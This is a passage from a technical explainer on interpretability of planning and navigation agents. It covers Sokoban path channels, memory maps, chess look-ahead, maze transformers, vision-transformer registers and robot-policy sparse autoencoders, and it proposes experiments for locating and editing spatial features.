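The kernels also explain why the agent usually prefers short routes, even though a path channel's activity doesn't measure a route's length. The two ends of a short plan meet sooner, so the agent normally follows that plan. To test this, the team wrote two partial plans into the memory at the start of a level, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. When each plan had two squares missing, the agent took the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter route. The experiment also shows an advantage of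 editing a memory. The team wrote the plans only once, whereas an edit to the maze agent disappears unless the analyst repeats it at every time step.

Convolutions work on a grid of any size, so in principle the agent can use the same kernels to plan on a larger board. However, the dense layer takes a flattened grid as input and has weights only for the 10×10 training size. The team replaced it with a small probe that predicts the next action from the memory. On large boards, activity still faded along long routes, and the agent failed a zigzag level once it was larger than 15×15. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve the level at sizes up to 25×25. A factor of 1.4 could make the activations chaotic.

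### Negative values and backtracking

The network also needs a way to drop a plan that runs into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it puts negative values in path channels at obstacles. The extension kernels copy these just as they copy positive ones, so a negative value at the end of a route spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, which lets an alternative take over.

They followed this in a 20×20 level. A plan growing backward from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. Negative activity spread back from the wall and weakened the plan at an earlier fork. A different branch then became active there and reached the box. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

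To test this more broadly, the team searched 512 levels for squares where a plan lost more than half its activity in one step, just after a neighbouring square had been negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for short-term channels because negative values in those channels also help settle competition between directions.

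However, the edit both removes a negative value and adds a positive one, which the extension kernels would copy into the neighbouring square. Some of the 85.1% could come from the added positive value. Setting the negative value to zero would test the effect of removing it alone.

The Heist agent also had negative values along its routes, but a ReLU may remove them before they reach the next layer. In the Sokoban agent, the memory's output is $o \odot \tanh(c)$, which can be negative, and the next convolution receives it unchanged.

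Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more agents trained from different random starting weights, and most of the agents had a clear pattern of competition between directions. They labelled the channels automatically and found an average of about 27 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels per agent. The findings are therefore unlikely to depend on one unusual training run. All five agents have the same architecture and play the same game, though, and the team warns that other networks may learn a different algorithm.

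### Maps in a vector memory

A vector LSTM can also store information about space. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. Each agent received only the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading, and its network contained no grids.

The agents with memory reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in unfamiliar houses, while agents without memory almost always failed. Performance improved as the memory was lengthened, up to about 1,000 past steps.

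The memory contained information that the agents never received directly. For instance, they had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier detected from the memory with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. With only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers, a classifier could still reach 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. So single entries of a vector memory can be readable, even though their position in the vector has no spatial meaning.

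Wijmans and colleagues also copied the memory of an agent that had finished a journey into a second agent, which then had to make the same journey. The second agent did far better with the copied memory than without it, and it took shortcuts instead of repeating the first agent's detours. They could also decode detailed maps of free space from the memory.

### Why a decoded map is hard to edit

Being able to decode a map from a memory doesn't mean that an analyst can change one place on it by overwriting one number. Suppose a memory has two entries, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which store whether two places, $a$ and $b$, are free:

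$$m_1 = a + b, \qquad m_2 = a - b$$

A decoder can recover both places exactly, since $a = (m_1 + m_2)/2$ and $b = (m_1 - m_2)/2$. But adding 1 to $m_1$ raises both $a$ and $b$ by 0.5. To raise $a$ alone by 1, an analyst has to add 1 to both entries. In a real memory, a change to one place might require small changes to hundreds of entries.

Even editing the right combination may not affect the agent's behaviour. If a third entry holds a copy of $a$, and the policy uses only that copy, changing $m_1$ and $m_2$ alters the decoded map but not what the agent does. A decoder can show that the information is present without identifying which copy the policy uses.

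A decoder for a vector memory also needs more scrutiny. In a ConvLSTM, the same 160 weights can read every square, and the same vector can write a move into any of them. Bush and colleagues point out that local probes like these only make sense if the agent stores its concepts locally. With a vector memory, a linear decoder needs separate weights for each square, which means 983,040 weights for five labels on an 8×8 board and a memory of 3,072 numbers. Such a decoder has much more capacity to learn typical layouts from its training data and fill in squares that the memory holds little information about.

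A vector memory can still be edited. Copying the whole memory clearly changed what the second agent did, and an analyst could also add a probe's vector for one place, as in Sokoban. But the analyst would have to find and test a separate vector for each place, and success with one would be weak evidence that the others work.

In a Procgen agent with an LSTM after the IMPALA network, the convolutional layers should still contain the maps, so they are the natural place to start. An analyst could write a false cheese marker there for a few time steps and then stop. If the agent kept heading for that place, the false location must have entered its memory. If it turned back at once, the policy was probably relying on the current image. A variant of Maze that requires memory would suit this test better than the standard game, where the agent can see the cheese at every step and has little reason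 to remember it.

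## Checking a finding against transformer policies

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, divides its input into pieces called tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, instead of a stack of grids in which an analyst could look for cheese. To read a location, an analyst has to know which token stands for which place and whether that token's vector still describes that place after several layers.

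### What replaces the grid

In each layer, every token can collect information from every other token. If $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$, one attention head changes it to

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,W x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ are linear functions of $x_i$ and $x_j$. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each $i$. A layer runs several heads side by side, then applies a small dense network to each token separately.

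Suppose one entry of a token's vector is 6 if its image patch contains cheese and 0 otherwise, and three tokens have the values 0, 0 and 6. If the first token attends only to the third and $W$ copies this entry, the first token's value becomes 0 + 6 = 6, as if its own patch contained cheese. A transformer can move information across the whole image in one layer, whereas convolutions spread it gradually.

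The term $x_i$ on the right works against this because, like a residual connection, it carries the token's original content forward, though later layers can still cancel it.

Shuffling the tokens shuffles attention's outputs in the same way, so attention alone can't distinguish a wall beside the cheese from a wall across the maze. Designers therefore add a position code. Some networks learn a separate vector for each position, while rotary codes make attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. With separate vectors, a transformer has no built-in translation equivariance, so a marker for cheese in the top left could differ from one in the bottom right unless training makes them alike.

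Token vectors also mostly lack the privileged basis that ReLU and pooling give the maze network's channels, because weight matrices multiply them directly. A marker in a transformer is therefore more likely to be a combination of vector entries than a single entry comparable to channel 55.

How an analyst finds a place depends on the input format.

| Format | What a token starts as | Finding the token for a place |
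|---|---|---|
| Board or image | One square or patch | Same token every time |
| Maze written as symbols | A coordinate, a connecting symbol or punctuation | Depends on where the text mentions the place |
| Robot policy with images and language | An image patch or part of an instruction | Same token every time for patches, none for words |

### One token per chess square

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. They fine-tuned it to use only the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned network performed as well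 as the original.

The team selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then resampled at a single place by running the network on the original board and replacing one square's vector, in one layer, with the vector from the changed board.

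The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the best move would land mattered most in late layers. In the middle layers, the most important square was often one the player would move to only on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's vector at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

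Like the one-cell edit in Maze, this edit changes only one location, but it replaces 768 numbers instead of one and uses values the network produced. The result shows that the square holds information the network depends on, which is evidence that location-based reading also works in this transformer. But Jenner and colleagues didn't write a new future move into a square, so their work doesn't test retargeting (making a network head for a chosen place).

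Attention also lets the analyst edit the connection between two places. In one head, the landing square of the first move often attended strongly to the landing square of the player's next move. Zeroing that one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

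The team also trained a probe to find the later landing square. Let $h_y$ be the vector at square $y$ and $t_1$ the landing square of the first move. The probe's probability for each square is

$$\Pr(y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Like a 1x1 probe, this probe uses the same weights for every square, in this case the matrices $U$ and $V$. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

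Leela's output layer scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so each token has to keep information about its own square. Jenner and colleagues therefore expected to find information about future moves at the squares those moves involve. A policy that averages its tokens, or picks an action from one summary token, doesn't require this, so its architecture gives less reason to expect information to be readable at particular tokens.

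The choice of puzzles also favours the result. In 83% of them, up from 47% before the team filtered the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

Even when a future move can be read from the network's activations, it may not determine what the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that it calls forgotten, to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. The maze agent may have a similar conflict between a cheese marker and its habit of going to the corner.

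### A maze written as a sequence

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each maze is a list of connections between neighbouring squares, in random order, followed by the start, the goal and the correct path. A connection takes four tokens: one square's coordinates, a connecting symbol, the other square's coordinates and a semicolon. The models learned by predicting the next token of example solutions rather than by trial and error.

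The team looked for a representation of the maze in the vector of a single token, the one that marks the start of the path. This token comes just before the model's answer, so its vector can include information from the whole maze description. They trained a separate linear probe for each possible wall. In their best model, which solved 82.4% of one set of 6×6 mazes without a mistake, the probes worked best in layer 2 and could reconstruct nearly the whole maze. Their average accuracy slightly overstates how well they work, because the outer walls are always there and a probe can predict them without using any information from the vector.

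The maze map that Ivanitskiy and colleagues found in transformers resembles a map in a vector memory more than a map in a channel, since reading a 6×6 maze takes 144 separate linear probes with 256 weights each. A smaller model trained only on mazes without forks didn't develop a clear linear map. In the best model, the map became clearer at the same times as performance improved, but the researchers made no edits, so their probes don't show that a model uses the map.

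Training still produced some spatial structure that the format doesn't contain. The coordinate tokens started with unrelated vectors, but after training, tokens for nearby squares had similar ones.

In a later study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), the useful tokens were the semicolons. Several first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which hold the two connected squares. The semicolon thus comes to represent the corridor between them.

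Even this rule changes along the sequence. In Stan, one of the two models, the heads switch after position 100 to attending five and seven places back, so each semicolon receives information about the connection before its own. A loop-free 5×5 maze has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens, so later positions may have been less common in Stan's training.

Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors after the first layer, then used decision trees to find the features that indicated each connection. The second model, Terry, uses rotary position embeddings and has one feature for each connection. Stan uses learned position embeddings and combines a general semicolon feature with a feature for the specific connection. Autoencoders trained on the Heist agent had not revealed a one-to-one match between features and targets.

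The team added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small sample of mazes, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 mazes and checked whether the model's path changed to suit the altered maze.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, 35% of additions succeeded and every removal failed. The removals failed because the mazes in that test had more connections than Stan could handle, so these failures are weak evidence about the features. Stan couldn't solve such mazes when they were given as text, but it could sometimes use an extra connection that the team added as a feature.

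Adding a connection is a stronger edit than removing one, which may explain part of the difference. An added connection has no semicolon of its own, so the team wrote its feature at every semicolon (35 in a loop-free 6×6 maze). Removing a connection changes only one semicolon in practice, since the feature is almost always zero at the others. The removed connection's coordinate tokens also remain in the sequence, so later layers could read the connection from them again.

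These mazes are evidence that a transformer can have location features that affect its route. They are also evidence against reusing the method for editing channel 55, where the position of the edit determines the target. To edit a connection in the transformer, one chooses the feature for that connection and makes the same edit at every semicolon.

### Image patches that stop describing their place

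Each token in an image transformer starts as one square patch of a picture, so these models seem closer to the Procgen setting. However, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these tokens lose much of their local content. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, most token vectors have a norm (length) below 100, while about 2% exceed 150. The long vectors usually belong to plain background patches that look like their neighbours.

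A linear classifier correctly predicted the position of a token's patch 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% for high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were more informative about the whole image. A classifier given one of them identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network detects patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

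This could mislead someone who assumes each token describes only its own part of the image. For example, a photograph might show a plane on the right and empty sky on the left. If a sky token stores the type of plane, a probe for planes may respond on the left, where there is no plane. Deleting that token might also make the network worse at recognising the plane, which would seem to confirm the mistake.

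The remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with them, the long patch vectors disappeared and performance mostly held steady or improved. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on more models. They labelled the longest 2% of each model's vectors as high-norm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a single token.

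| Model | Image class, ordinary | Image class, high-norm | Position, ordinary | Position, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

The high-norm tokens in DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M hold more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens do, but only those in DINOv2-G lose much information about their position. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, even ordinary tokens reveal little about their position. The high-norm tokens in these two models do lose other local information, because they are much worse than ordinary tokens for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch.

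Swin and PVT, which shrink their grids in stages somewhat as the IMPALA network does, don't follow the pattern. PVT may have a perfect score because the longest vector always falls in the same cell, which would let a classifier predict its position without using any other information.

The replication also found high-norm tokens in some models with fewer than 300 million parameters, correcting the claim that only large models are affected. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause an open question. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute the artifacts to "lazy aggregation", in which a network uses background patches as a shortcut for the meaning of the whole image. They argue that this results from attention across the whole image combined with training signals that describe the image only coarsely. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained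 Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and shows how to add registers to a trained model without retraining it.

A high norm isn't a reliable sign of global information either. In image-generating transformers, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the registers with the highest norms were the least useful for classifying the image, while those with moderate norms held varied information about it. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) extends the work to sparse autoencoders, which may help separate the different roles.

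Registers may also have a drawback for interpretability. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that a network's summary of an image could draw on the registers instead of the patches. The patches would then be easier to read, but the summary would be harder to trace back to a location in the image.

These models all work on images and none of them plays a game, but Shi and colleagues' explanation suggests a prediction for game policies. Reward is a coarse signal about the whole screen, and Procgen images often have large plain areas, such as the padding around a small maze. A transformer policy might therefore store the cheese's location, or the direction to go next, in a token for a patch of wall. A quick first check would be to plot the length of every token's vector, and a second would be to test whether each token's position can still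 be read from it.

### Robot policies

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5, mostly in simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in its place.

The team looked for features tied to phases of a task. They recorded the path of the robot's gripper and picked out the moments needed to approximate the path with straight lines. They grouped similar moments into events, such as approaching, grasping or releasing an object, then ranked features by how sharply their activation changed at those events.

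This ranking would miss a feature like channel 55. It subtracts a feature's average before measuring change, so a feature that stayed equally active on the bowl throughout the task would score close to zero. The ranking found no place or object features, but that is not evidence that the models lack them. The team also says that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, even though the events have readable labels.

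To edit a feature, Jin and colleagues multiplied its activation by a number $\alpha$. If $z$ is the list of features before the edit and $z'$ the list after it, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Adding only the difference preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This precaution matters for OpenVLA. Replacing its activations with the plain reconstruction in layer 31 cut its success rate from 68.0% to 34.8%, although the reconstruction captured 99.5% of the variance. A small error on paper can still ruin a policy that has to act many times in a row.

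The main score was the share of tasks the robot completed with one highly ranked feature set to zero. Ranges span the results across the tested layers.

| Part of the model | No edit | Event features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language layers | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, layers that produce actions | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

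In OpenVLA, the event ranking found features that mattered more than random ones. In π0.5's action layers, editing features chosen only for being very active caused the same collapse in success, so the effect wasn't specific to events. A drop in success is also weaker evidence than an edit that sends the robot somewhere new, because it shows only that the edit did damage.

The team therefore measured movement as well. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 lifted the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and changing another lifted it 7.2 cm higher in a second task. Every trial still succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample, not the ranking. On a real robot that had to approach red or yellow chips, scaling features changed how close the arm came to the chips named in the instruction, but the team couldn't reliably choose which colour it approached. Choosing the colour would have been the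 closest equivalent to retargeting the maze agent.

### Transformers trained on Procgen

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained a transformer policy on CoinRun. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid, and each grid position becomes a token for a four-layer transformer. Pandev used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the image affects an output, but didn't look for features that track the coin or edit any activations. The well-separated clusters that the study reports in the transformer agent's "latent space" come from a separate network that Pandev trained on the agent's screen images, so they describe what the agent saw, not how its own layers represent it.

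The agent trained on only ten levels for a million steps. The earlier CoinRun networks had few readable features even when trained on 100 levels, so this agent is unlikely to have many. No one has tested whether Procgen transformers also have target-tracking features.

The closest experiment with a transformer trained partly by reinforcement learning uses a different game. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets and has to work out a hidden rule from its mistakes. The agent receives the board as a sequence of tokens, with separate tokens for each object's coordinates, shape, colour and size. A sparse autoencoder found features that matched the chosen shape or bucket. For example, one feature was active when the agent began by testing whether circles belong in bucket 1.

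The agent outputs an object's coordinates before it outputs a bucket, so it must represent a location at that point. The team didn't test for location features, however, and made no edits. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's actions, which favours features related to the choice of action.

A direct test in Maze would be fairly simple. Splitting a 64×64 image into patches of 4×4 pixels would give 256 tokens, spaced like the 16×16 grid that contains channel 55. The agent should train with cheese anywhere in the maze, because cheese near one corner could give the tokens there a special role for reasons unrelated to the architecture. An analyst could then train a 1×1 probe for cheese on half of the patches and test it on the other half. If the probe failed on the new patches, the network would probably be encoding cheese differently in different places. If it worked,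 the analyst could add the probe's vector to the token at a chosen place and see whether the mouse goes there.

The experiment should also vary the output layer. One version of the agent could flatten all its tokens, as the IMPALA network flattens its grids, and another could choose its action from a single summary token. Both would have the same attention layers, so a difference between them would help show how much the output layer affects whether information about each location stays at that location's token.
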